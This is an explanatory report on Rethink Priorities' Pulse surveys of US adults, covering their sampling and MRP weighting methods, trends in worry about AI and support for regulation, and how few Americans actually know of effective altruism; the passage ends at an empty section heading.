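# Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of US attitudes to AI risk and effective altruism

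## How Pulse began and how it makes its estimates

Pulse is a repeated survey of US adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Its questions cover worry about artificial intelligence, views on how AI development should proceed, awareness of effective altruism, and how much people value different charitable causes. Rethink Priorities has published results from two waves. Wave 1 ran from July to September 2024 and had 4,890 respondents after quality checks. Wave 2 ran from February to April 2025 and had about 5,600.

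Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a community whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good. Many promote donations to unusually cost-effective charities, often in global health or farmed animal welfare. Others choose careers that address threats to the long-term future, such as pandemics and advanced AI.

Rethink Priorities came out of this community. Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded it in 2018 because too few organisations were comparing charitable options rigorously, according to *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025). It now advises funders on animal welfare, global health and the long-term future. Surveys are a small part of its work. The survey team's estimated expenses for 2025 were $355,000 out of $5.75 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities*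 (2025), and most of the team's projects are private commissions. The organisation has a stake in some of what Pulse measures, which is one reason to look closely at the method.

### From a monthly plan to two waves

David Moss and Jamie Elsey, who posts as Jamie E, announced the project under the name EA Pulse in September 2022, in *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* (Moss and Jamie E, 2022). They gave it two purposes. One was to track awareness of EA, attitudes to it and support for its causes over time, so that people building the movement could see whether their outreach was missing or putting off some groups. The other was to run questions that EA organisations asked for, such as questions about support for a particular policy or reactions to a message.

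Both waves included work done on request. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the report on Wave 1, includes a requested question about whether most Americans could and should give 10% of their income to charities for people in poor countries. Rethink Priorities' *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* covers a part of Wave 2 done in collaboration with FarmKind, an organisation that promotes effective giving for farmed animals. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* notes that the second wave also asked about people's plans to donate after the cuts to USAID, the US foreign aid agency.

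Moss and Jamie E originally planned something much more ambitious than what followed. They intended to survey several thousand people every month for a 12-month trial and publish the results on a public dashboard. They began with the United States because online samples are easier to get there, detailed population statistics exist to correct them, and many organisations want to know about American opinion in particular. Alexander Saeri, who had helped run an Australian COVID-19 survey every three weeks, asked in a comment on the announcement whether attitudes change from month to month. Moss agreed that fundamental attitudes probably don't, but thought awareness of a little-known idea might, especially after press coverage. He thought frequent rounds would also suit organisations with urgent questions.

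The team had already run a one-off survey of this type for *How many people have heard of effective altruism*. They questioned 6,130 people in April 2022 and weighted the answers to represent the US population.

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was to fund the monthly version. Its grant covered the fieldwork and 0.3 of a full-time post. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Rethink Priorities had to look for another funder. The collapse was also relevant to the attitudes Pulse was meant to measure, because the head of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted EA.

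A year after the first announcement, Moss and Jamie E (2023) reported in *Re-announcing Pulse* that they had found funding for one year and would run the survey quarterly. In a footnote, they regretted that the delay had caused Pulse to miss the FTX crisis, when large-scale tracking of attitudes to EA would have been most useful, and the rise in public interest in AI risk during 2023. Some pre-test data on both subjects could partly fill the gap. They concluded that a tracking survey has to be running before the event it is meant to measure.

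A pilot began on July 18, 2024, and the main survey ran from July 25 to September 16. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of EA causes, paid for the survey. Pulse includes questions about whether people have heard of certain organisations, including Open Philanthropy.

Wave 2 followed in early 2025. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) expected a third wave later that year, but no results from one had appeared by early December 2026. In November 2025, Davis and colleagues listed the second wave among the year's achievements but did not list a third among the new survey projects they sought money for. An August 2026 update from Rethink Priorities does not mention Pulse either. The newest Pulse data therefore date from April 2025 and are more than a year and a half old, which is a long time for opinions about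 AI. Two waves are enough to compare two periods but too few to separate a lasting trend from a temporary movement, except where an earlier survey asked the same question.

### From one answer to a national estimate

Rethink Priorities documents the Wave 1 method in some detail, and it is easiest to understand by following a single answer. One respondent might be a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio with a college degree. Pulse asks her how much she worries in daily life about the negative effects of AI on herself and society. She picks "a fair amount", the middle of five answers ranging from "not at all" to "nearly all the time".

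CloudResearch, a company that recruits through opt-in panels, supplied all the Wave 1 respondents. Members of these panels have signed up to answer online questionnaires in return for some reward. Respondents learned what the survey was about only after entering it, to avoid a sample full of people with a special interest in charity. CloudResearch also used quotas, or target numbers for each type of person. The targets for age, sex, race, income, region and education came from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large continuing household survey, and the target for party came from Gallup polls. The questionnaire was in English only.

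Her answer counts only if she gets through the quality checks. Of the 8,034 people who started, 39% did not.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the survey | 8,034 | |
| Passed the first attention checks and did not quit early | 5,627 | 2,407 |
| Passed checks for bots, duplicates and fraud | 5,207 | 420 |
| Passed the final check for implausible answers | 4,890 | 317 |

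The final check removes people who repeatedly fail to tick things that nearly everyone knows, or who repeatedly claim to know things that Rethink Priorities made up. Over three quarters of the losses come earlier, at the stage that combines people who failed an attention check with people who gave up. Rethink Priorities doesn't report these two groups separately, although dropping people who click at random improves the estimates, while losing people who are bored by the subject removes real opinions.

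Not everyone who remains sees every question. In Wave 1, for example, 60% of respondents rated how much they supported donations to each cause, and the other 40% rated how important each cause was. A particular result can therefore be based on well under 4,890 people.

Even with quotas, the 4,890 respondents don't exactly match the US population. One way to correct for this would be to sort them into narrow groups, average the answers in each, and weight each group by its share of the population, but the groups soon become tiny. Splitting the sample by state (with the District of Columbia), sex and four age brackets gives 408 groups with an average of 12 people in each. Adding three party categories reduces the average to four.

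Rethink Priorities uses multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to get around this. The regression step estimates how each characteristic goes with the answer across the whole sample. For a yes-or-no question, a model of this kind has roughly the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + state effect + age effect + education effect + …

where p is the chance that a person with those characteristics says yes. A question with five answers needs a chance for each of the five, but the principle is the same. "Multilevel" means that the model treats the effects for, say, the different states as a family. If only a handful of people in Wyoming reply, the model pulls the Wyoming estimate towards what it would expect of a similar state, so that a few odd answers cannot swing it far. The woman in Ohio adds a little information about Ohioans, women, graduates, people of her age and Republicans,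 all at once.

The Wave 1 model includes state, region, age, education, household income, sex, race and party. It lets the difference between the sexes vary by race, and the effect of education vary by age. It also includes the Republican share of each state's vote in the 2020 presidential election, which helps inform the estimates for states with few respondents.

Poststratification then puts the groups back together in their real proportions. For every combination of characteristics, the model supplies an estimated answer and the census data supply a head count. The national figure is the average of the group estimates, with each group counted according to its size:

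population estimate = Σ (group estimate × group size) / total population

An example with invented numbers shows what this does. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with a degree and 150 million without. A survey reaches 1,000 of them, but 600 have degrees. Half of the graduates say they worry about AI, and 30% of the others do. The raw result is 420 worried people out of 1,000, or 42%. Poststratification gives

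(50% × 100 million + 30% × 150 million) / 250 million = 38%

The raw figure was too high because graduates, who worry more in this example, filled too much of the sample.

Adjusting for party takes an extra step because the census does not record it. Rethink Priorities used another multilevel regression to estimate how party identification is distributed within each demographic group, and added the result to the census table. The adjustment for party therefore relies on modeled population shares, unlike the adjustments for age and sex.

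MRP has good precedents. Rethink Priorities cites a well-known 2015 paper in which Wei Wang and colleagues applied it to polls of Xbox users, most of them young men, and obtained forecasts of the 2012 presidential election in line with those of leading poll analysts. Those forecasts could be checked against the election result, but Pulse's estimates of worry about AI can't be checked in the same way because there is no equivalent national count.

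For some results, Rethink Priorities weights the respondents directly instead of using MRP. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on region, age, education, income, sex, race and party, a procedure called raking. This loses some precision, because the answers of a few heavily weighted people then count for a lot. In the invented example, each graduate would get a weight of 0.67 and each non-graduate 1.5, and by the usual approximation the 1,000 respondents would provide about as much information as 857 equally weighted ones. Rethink Priorities widens the margins of error for the weighted Pulse results to account for this loss.

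### Comparing two sets of answers

Many Pulse findings are comparisons: worry in one year against worry in another, or ratings of one cause against ratings of a different one. Rethink Priorities often expresses them as a probability of superiority, the chance that a random answer from one set is higher than a random answer from the other, with ties counted as half:

probability of superiority = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

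A value of 0.5 means that neither set of answers tends to be higher, and a value of 1 means that every answer in the first set is higher than every answer in the second. When the same people have rated both items, as with two causes, the measure compares each person's two ratings.

Counting half of the ties makes a large difference on a question with only five possible answers. Rethink Priorities reports a value of 58% for worry about AI in Wave 1 compared with April 2023. Based on the published percentages for each answer, a random answer from 2024 is higher than a random one from 2023 about 43% of the time, lower about 28%, and the same about 29%. Adding half of the ties to the 43% gives the 58%.

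Similar values in Jamie E and Moss, of 57% and 59%, indicate a modest upward shift in the answers as a whole. Jamie E and Moss explain them as the share of US adults who would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. That is too strong, because the surveys had different respondents and so cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, and because ties make up a good part of each percentage.

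### What the error intervals leave out

Rethink Priorities publishes a 95% highest density interval with each main estimate. This is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability, given the model and the data. It reflects chance variation in which panel members answered and the model's uncertainty about the size of each effect. The width varies between results, so the survey has no single margin of error. As a rough guide, a simple random sample of 4,890 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way on an evenly split question, and a sample half that size would have a margin of about 2 points.

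Those intervals are correct only if the panel members in each group resemble the rest of that group. In the invented country, if 30% of the non-graduates who join survey panels worry about AI but only 25% of all non-graduates do, the true national share is 35%. The survey would still report 38%, and questioning ten times as many panel members would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people who join panels may be unusual in ways the demographic adjustments don't capture, and that the full uncertainty is greater than the published margins.

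People who answer online questionnaires for rewards probably spend more time on computers than other people of the same age and education, and may have used AI tools more. This could make them calmer or more anxious about AI, and Pulse's own data can't show which. The survey also excludes adults who can't take it in English.

Estimates of very rare answers are even more easily distorted. One per cent of the Wave 1 sample is 49 people. If recruitment happened to bring in 30 more people from a group that knows EA well, the share would rise from 1% to 1.6%.

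The main alternative to an opt-in panel is a probability-based panel, whose organisers invite people selected at random instead of accepting volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used one for its survey of attitudes to AI in June and July 2026. Many of those invited decline, but random selection removes the self-selection that opt-in panels start from. It is also expensive, and samples tend to be smaller. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) is based on 1,320 respondents, for whom the simple margin would be about 2.7 points. Pulse has a larger sample, but that sample is less certain to represent the population. The larger size helps a great deal in measuring differences of one or two points between subgroups, but how people were recruited matters more when estimating what share of Americans hold some view.

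Estimates of change over time can be more reliable than estimates of levels. If panel members always worry three points more than everyone else, the excess cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. That works only if respondents were recruited in the same way for both waves, and the public reports on Wave 2 give few details about recruitment. Neither *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), which covers EA, nor the same authors' report on AI names the panel provider, the funder, the number of people who started the survey or the quality checks. Both give the months of fieldwork, the approximate sample size and the characteristics used in poststratification, which are the same as in Wave 1, and both note that the number of respondents varies by question.

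The team may well have kept the Wave 1 arrangements, which would fit the sample size and question wording, but this is unconfirmed. Most differences between the two waves are so small that a change of panel or a stricter attention check could produce them even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparison with 2023 is harder still, because those answers about AI came from a different panel.

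## What the surveys found about AI

### Daily worry

Pulse's main question about AI asks how much people worry in daily life about its negative effects. Rethink Priorities first asked it before Pulse began, in an online poll in April 2023, then repeated it in June 2023 and in both waves of Pulse.

The wording was a response to a YouGov poll from the same spring, in which 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out that "very concerned" could mean that people think the outcome is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Elsey and Moss wanted a simpler measure of how much AI was on people's minds.

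| How much people worry | April 2023 | June 2023 | Wave 1 (2024) | Wave 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | about 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot | 7% | about 8% with the row below | 11% | about 15% with the row below |
| Nearly all the time | under 1% | | 3% | |
| Respondents | 2,444 | 2,407 | 4,890 | about 5,600 |

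The figures marked "about" come from subtracting the other answers from the published totals. In every survey, most respondents chose one of the two lowest answers, but their share fell from 71% to 56%. It is hard to say whether the remaining 44% is a lot. Rethink Priorities noted in 2023 that it had no figures for how much people worried about other issues to compare it with.

The table has enough data to recalculate the reported 58% probability of superiority for Wave 1 against April 2023. The first step is to multiply the share of Wave 1 respondents who gave each answer by the share of April 2023 respondents who gave a lower one, counting "under 1%" as 1%.

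| Wave 1 answer | Share in Wave 1 | Share giving a lower answer in April 2023 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a little bit | 41% | 27% | 11.1% |
| A fair amount | 27% | 71% | 19.2% |
| A lot | 11% | 92% | 10.1% |
| Nearly all the time | 3% | 99% | 3.0% |

The products add up to about 43%, the chance that the 2024 answer is the higher of the two. The chance of a tie is just under 30%, found by multiplying the shares for each matching answer (19% × 27% for "not at all", 41% × 44% for "only a little bit", and so on) and adding the results. The Wave 1 shares add up to 101% because of rounding. After correcting for this, the 2024 answer is higher in 42.9% of pairs, tied in 29.3% and lower in the remaining 28%. Adding half of the ties to the higher pairs gives 57.6%, or 58% when rounded.

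With the answers scored from 0 to 4, the average rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. The published percentages don't show what share of Americans became more worried. They are equally consistent with about 11% of adults moving from the bottom two answers into the top three while nobody else changed, and with many more people moving in both directions.

### How much of the rise is real

Eight points of the 15-point fall in the two lowest answers came between June 2023 and the summer of 2024, which is also when the survey changed panels. The April and June 2023 polls barely differ. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) puts the probability of superiority for June against April at 52%, with an uncertainty range that includes no change. The probability is 56% for Wave 1 against June 2023 and 51% (interval 50% to 52%) for Wave 2 against Wave 1.

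Both 2023 polls recruited through Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants, and the June poll set no quotas. Wave 1 used CloudResearch panels with quotas. The statistical adjustment covers much the same characteristics in each case, so it should mostly correct for differences in the mix of ages or parties, but not for differences in how comfortable respondents are with technology. In the April 2023 data, Rethink Priorities found that people who used the internet less often tended to be more concerned about AI. If CloudResearch reaches more of those people, measured worry would rise even if no one's views had changed.

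Rethink Priorities reweighted both 2023 samples by how often people used the internet, and the estimates hardly moved, which suggests that any effect of this type is not large. But internet use is only a rough guide to how someone feels about new technology, and the check compares people within Prolific, not across the two panels. Careless answering could also matter. Someone who clicks at random is as likely to choose "nearly all the time" as any other answer. Almost nobody chose it in April 2023, so even a few random clickers who slipped past the quality checks would noticeably raise its share.

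Pew Research Center's surveys are a useful outside comparison because they draw on the same randomly recruited panel from year to year. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and was 51% in 2024. Pew found no increase over roughly the period in which Rethink Priorities found its largest one. Both results can be right, since someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could worry much more a year later and still give Pew the same answer. Daily worry likely did increase somewhat between 2023 and 2024, given how fast AI tools spread, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the change of panel may account for a good part of what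 Rethink Priorities measured.

The reasons for any increase are also unknown. In a comment on *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024), Moss said the surveys had not directly examined why worry was rising. When the team asked people in 2023 why they agreed with a statement about extinction risk, respondents mentioned warnings from technology experts, the *Terminator* films and their own impression that AI was learning too fast to handle.

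Rethink Priorities found in Wave 2 that women worried more than men, people with lower incomes more than people with higher incomes, and Democrats more than Republicans, with Independents in between. In April 2023, worry had varied little between such groups, and the income difference was reversed, with better-off people slightly more likely to worry a little instead of not at all.

The Wave 2 report contradicts itself about how worry differs by race. Rethink Priorities lists white adults among the more worried groups in the opening summary, but lists non-white respondents in the main text, where it also comments that it is somewhat surprising that Asian Americans worry more than white adults. The main text is probably correct, because it discusses a specific result, but the contradiction makes the racial difference unsafe to cite.

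### Four statements about AI development

People who worry about AI may want different things done about it, so Pulse respondents also rate statements about AI development from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). In Wave 2, 2,818 people rated statements on danger and on acceleration. Half of them also rated a plain statement about ethics, and the other half rated a version that contrasted ethics with more speculative risks.

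| Statement | Main idea | Wave 2 average |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | Advanced AI could endanger humanity, so it needs research, oversight, regulation or even a pause | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Ethical problems like these deserve more focus than speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | Development should speed up to gain the benefits, instead of focusing on risks | −0.3 |

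The averages had hardly changed since Wave 1, apart from a very small increase in agreement with acceleration.

Support for the ethics statement was 0.4 points higher in the version that let people back action on bias and privacy without downgrading other risks. The public mostly doesn't see a conflict between concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe, though advocates who focus on one have sometimes treated those who focus on the other as rivals. In Wave 1, agreement with the danger statement and agreement with "ethics over speculation" had a rank correlation of 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put people in the same order. In Wave 2, the plain ethics statement correlated with the danger statement more strongly than the contrasting version did. Rethink Priorities concludes that these items reflect a broad tendency to be concerned about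 AI.

Survey respondents often agree with whatever statement they see, especially on subjects they haven't thought much about, and the answers may also partly reflect this tendency. It probably inflates the three positive averages and the correlations among them, but it can't explain the acceleration results. On net, respondents disagreed with the acceleration statement, and in Wave 1 agreement with it correlated negatively with agreement with both the danger statement (−0.34) and the ethics statement (−0.18). People who agreed with everything would have pushed those correlations up.

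In Wave 1, the probability of superiority of the danger and ethics statements over acceleration was about 73%. In Wave 2, every risk statement still beat acceleration by more than two to one. These figures again count ties as half, so the share of people who actually rated the risk statement higher is somewhat smaller. But these comparisons are much more reliable than those between years, because the same person rated both statements on the same day.

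Democrats agreed most with the risk statements, followed by Independents and then Republicans. Independents were about as negative as Democrats about acceleration, and Republicans were less negative. But Jacomassi reports in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that support for AI risk as a charitable cause was fairly even across the parties. Women agreed more than men with the risk statements and less with acceleration.

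People over 65 were the most supportive of the risk statements and the most opposed to acceleration. In Wave 1, every age group leaned against acceleration. By Wave 2, adults aged 18 to 24 and Asian Americans were the only groups in favour on average, and only slightly. Asian Americans may have worried more than white adults while also being more supportive of acceleration, which is odd but not contradictory, since someone can expect large benefits from a technology and still fear losing a job to it.

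### Regulation, pauses and the effect of wording

The danger statement combines a belief about AI with several remedies, and respondents could give only one answer to all of it. Someone might think AI is dangerous and want more research but oppose a pause. Someone else might favour regulation mainly because of fraud and doubt that AI threatens humanity. The average of 1.2 shows that people liked the statement as a whole, but Pulse didn't measure support for regulation separately.

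The separate figures come from the April 2023 poll, more than a year before Wave 1. Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no. They also estimated that 51% would support and 25% would oppose a pause in some kinds of AI research, which an open letter had recently called for. Democrats favored the agency more than others did, but support for the pause did not vary by party, perhaps because some people pictured companies pausing voluntarily.

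Elsey and Moss modeled several of their questions on existing polls to see how much the results depended on wording. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause. One version of its question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" had and added that others disagreed. They think this more neutral wording explains their lower figure. That may be right, but one of YouGov's three versions also included a short opposing argument, and support was still 60%.

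The contrast with Monmouth University is sharper. In January 2023, Monmouth asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and only 9% of Americans expected more good. Three months later, Elsey and Moss got 48%:

| Expected effect of AI | Monmouth, January 2023 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
| About equal | 46% | 19% |
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |

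Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspect made people imagine something hostile. Elsey and Moss also gave people more answer options, so they could lean slightly towards good. They mention Monmouth's smaller sample of 805, but chance error at that size is only three or four points, too small to explain a gap of 39.

Monmouth asked almost the same question as the April poll about an FDA-like regulator, but found 55% in favour and 41% against. Most of that 15-point difference in support must come from something other than wording, such as the sample or the news in between. If the Prolific panel was unusually relaxed about technology, that would help explain its optimism about whether AI will do more good than harm. It would also support the suspicion that the 2023 figures for daily worry were too low.

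### Extinction

In the June 2023 poll, Jamie E and Moss asked about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. The statement, which many prominent AI researchers and executives had signed, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When they asked about support instead of agreement, the figures were 58% in favour and 22% opposed.

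The CAIS statement is so general that people can agree with it without supporting any particular policy, and those who disagree aren't necessarily indifferent to AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up with a new sample, sorted the reasons that opponents gave. The most common, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. About 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Some of those who didn't believe AI would cause extinction still wanted it monitored for other harms.

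Jamie E and Moss also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled the mean up. An estimated 13% of adults would put the chance at exactly zero.

These answers depend heavily on the format of the question. In April, when respondents chose from words rather than giving a number, 66% had picked "not at all likely". Part of the difference comes from the time horizon, since the April questions covered the next 10 and 50 years. But many people who would call an event "not at all likely" evidently don't write zero when asked for a number, and few have a settled probability to report. When the April poll asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

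### Opinion since early 2025

Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be stabilising as people got used to AI, and planned to test this with a third wave of the survey. Without that wave, the best evidence comes from other pollsters, none of whom ask about daily worry in the same words.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was nearly flat in Pew's surveys, at 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, but Quinnipiac University's polls found more pessimism than in 2025. The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025, as Wave 2 was finishing, to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. It was 53% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities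 also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to a trend table from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The two series are compatible, because a person can move from expecting some good to expecting harm while staying in Pew's middle category of "equally concerned and excited". Together they make it unlikely that opinion simply settled after Wave 2, though daily worry may or may not have risen too.

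Although Pew's total held steady, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The mild enthusiasm for acceleration that Pulse found among the youngest adults in early 2025 may therefore be out of date. Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026) reports that an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC similarly found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

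In that poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Pulse found a party gap in the same direction, but its only item about speed is the acceleration statement. Quinnipiac's September poll covered policy more directly than anything in Pulse, and 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

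The same Quinnipiac poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above the 44% in Pulse who said they worried at least a fair amount, but differences between the questions could explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked people to react to a frightening possibility, while Pulse asks how often AI worries them in daily life. A survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 measured both kinds of concern in the same people. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of them thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

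## Awareness of effective altruism and support for its causes

### How 12% becomes about 1%

In both waves, about 12% of US adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but most of them probably hadn't. After checking what respondents knew about it, Jamie E and Moss estimated that 1% to 2% of adults had actually heard of it, or about 1% or less by a stricter standard.

Respondents first saw a list of terms and ticked the ones they had heard of. Most were real, such as "evidence-based medicine", but Rethink Priorities had made up "Globally Neutral Advocacy" as a lure, to show how many people claim to know things that don't exist. About 8% of adults claimed to have heard of it.

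In a YouGov poll, 22% of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism (EA). Rethink Priorities' reply, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, gives several reasons why some people wrongly claim to know of it. Some like to seem knowledgeable. Others recognise the separate words and assume they have heard the phrase before. Some confuse EA with reciprocal altruism, a theory in biology about animals taking turns to help each other.

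The 8% result for the lure shows that false claims are common, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are for another term, because the number depends on how familiar the term sounds. "Effective giving", which sounds like ordinary English, got 21%, while "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, got only 5%. Subtracting the lure's 8% from EA's 12% therefore doesn't establish that 4% of adults know of EA.

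Rethink Priorities therefore asked the people who ticked "effective altruism" whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to write a short explanation. In Wave 1, a trained coder and Claude Sonnet, a language model, each judged every explanation using the same criteria. Rethink Priorities then re-assessed the cases where the two disagreed.

An explanation met the permissive standard if it touched on EA's core ideas, even loosely. To meet the stringent standard, it had to refer clearly to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or to someone linked to the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. In a comment on Jamie E and Moss, Moss reported that 39 people in Wave 1 met the stringent standard and another 34 met only the permissive one, together 1.5% of the sample. If 12% of the sample ticked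 the term, only one in eight of those roughly 590 people met either standard.

People who have heard of EA but forgotten what it means will fail the test, while people who have never heard of it may pass the permissive standard by working out the meaning from the words "effective altruism". Respondents to the April 2022 survey were surprisingly good at this. In that survey, 10% of the people who met the stringent standard also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure term that only 3% of all respondents ticked. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* suggests that some of them had looked up EA before explaining it.

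| Survey | Claimed | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Wave 1 (2024) | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| Wave 2 (2025) | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The fall in measured awareness since 2022 probably comes mostly from changes in method. The 2022 survey used a different panel, and everyone who ticked the term had to explain it, including people who admitted they didn't really know what it meant. Rethink Priorities later added checks for copied answers. The October 2023 figures come from a small preliminary survey, with an interval of 1.7% to 4.4% for permissive awareness. The figures are too imprecise to show a small change in either direction, but they make it very unlikely that FTX's collapse made EA widely known.

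### Who has heard of it

Awareness of effective altruism (EA) rose with education and income in both waves. It was highest between the ages of about 25 and 45 and, in Wave 2, lowest among people over 65. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA in Wave 2. Much of this matches the movement's outreach, which has concentrated on young and highly educated people. But in 2022, people aged 18 to 24 were somewhat less likely to have heard of EA than those aged 25 to 44, so greater awareness among young people can't alone explain why the movement is young.

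Education may also affect the test itself, because people used to defining abstract terms are better at guessing what "effective altruism" means. Such guesses would mainly inflate the permissive figures.

Among people who had been to university, those who had attended an elite one were more likely to know of EA. The survey counted the 20 highest-ranked US universities and five others, including Oxford and Cambridge, as elite. In separate surveys at elite US universities, Rethink Priorities found that awareness could average more than 10%. EA can therefore be quite familiar to some groups even though national awareness is about 1%, and 1% of US adults is still more than 2.5 million people.

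Differences by race and party are less certain. In Wave 1, Black respondents were less likely to know of EA than white and Asian American respondents, and Republicans were slightly less likely to than Democrats and Independents. Both differences had narrowed by Wave 2. Only a few dozen respondents across all the groups were aware of EA, so this could easily be due to chance.

### Organisations and people

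Pulse respondents also ticked the organisations and public figures they had heard of. Rethink Priorities labels some of these "EA-related". This loose category includes OpenAI because EA has links with AI safety and some of its current or former board members were reportedly motivated by EA principles.

| Name | Claimed awareness, Wave 2 | Change since Wave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% | little or none |
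| OpenAI | 62% | +7 points |
| Gates Foundation | 59% | little or none |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, former head of FTX | 20% | −2 points |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 18% | +2 points |
| FTX | 16% | −3 points |
| GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities | 6% | little or none |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% | little or none |
| William MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in EA | 1–2% | little or none |
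| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | about 1% | little or none |

More Americans claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried than of EA, and far more than claimed to have heard of EA organisations. No more claimed to have heard of MacAskill than of a made-up person included to detect false claims of recognition. In Wave 1, about 2% of adults claimed to have heard of one such made-up person, "Jim Spacer".

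For most of these names, Rethink Priorities did not check whether respondents really knew them. In Wave 1, the Humane League, an animal charity, ranked among the best-known EA organisations. Readers suspected that respondents had confused it with the much larger Humane Society, and Moss agreed. The 6% for GiveWell may also be too high. Rethink Priorities also asked Wave 1 respondents about their own giving, and estimated that 54% of adults had donated in the past year. Only about 2% of donors had used a recognised charity evaluator, nearly always Charity Navigator, and only two respondents named GiveWell.

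### Opinions among people who know EA

Most respondents who knew of effective altruism viewed it positively. In Wave 1, 70% of those who met the permissive standard for awareness were positive about it and 22% were negative, compared with 51% and 38% of those who met the stringent standard. In Wave 2, 65% to 70% were positive and 20% to 28% were negative by either standard.

Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change between the waves. The stringent group seems to have become considerably more favorable to EA, but 39 people are too few to show this, since the simple margin of error is about 16 points either way.

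The FTX scandal appears to explain much of the negative opinion. Nine Wave 1 respondents alluded to it when they explained what EA was. All nine viewed EA negatively, and they gave over half of all the negative answers. Anyone who mentioned the scandal automatically met the stringent standard, because only someone who had come across EA would know of the connection. If the published percentages are close to a simple count, about 15 of the 39 people in the stringent group were negative. Excluding the nine would leave about 6 negative answers among 30 people, or 20%.

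A commenter asked whether people like EA less the more they know about it. Moss replied that the two standards measure how confident the coders are that someone has encountered EA, not how much that person knows, and that a specific but mistaken explanation can still meet the stringent standard. The same rough count suggests that hardly any of the 34 people who met only the permissive standard were negative about EA. Some of them may have guessed the meaning from the words and approved of an attractive phrase without knowing the movement.

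In Wave 2, people who had heard of FTX rated EA lower than those who had not, averaging 4.4 versus 5.6 in the stringent group and 4.5 versus 5.5 in the permissive group. Most people in the permissive group who viewed EA negatively had heard of FTX. Jamie E warned that telling EA's current admirers about FTX would not necessarily turn them against EA, since some critics may have encountered EA only through the scandal, and others may have already disliked EA and found FTX a convenient example.

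### Reactions to a short description

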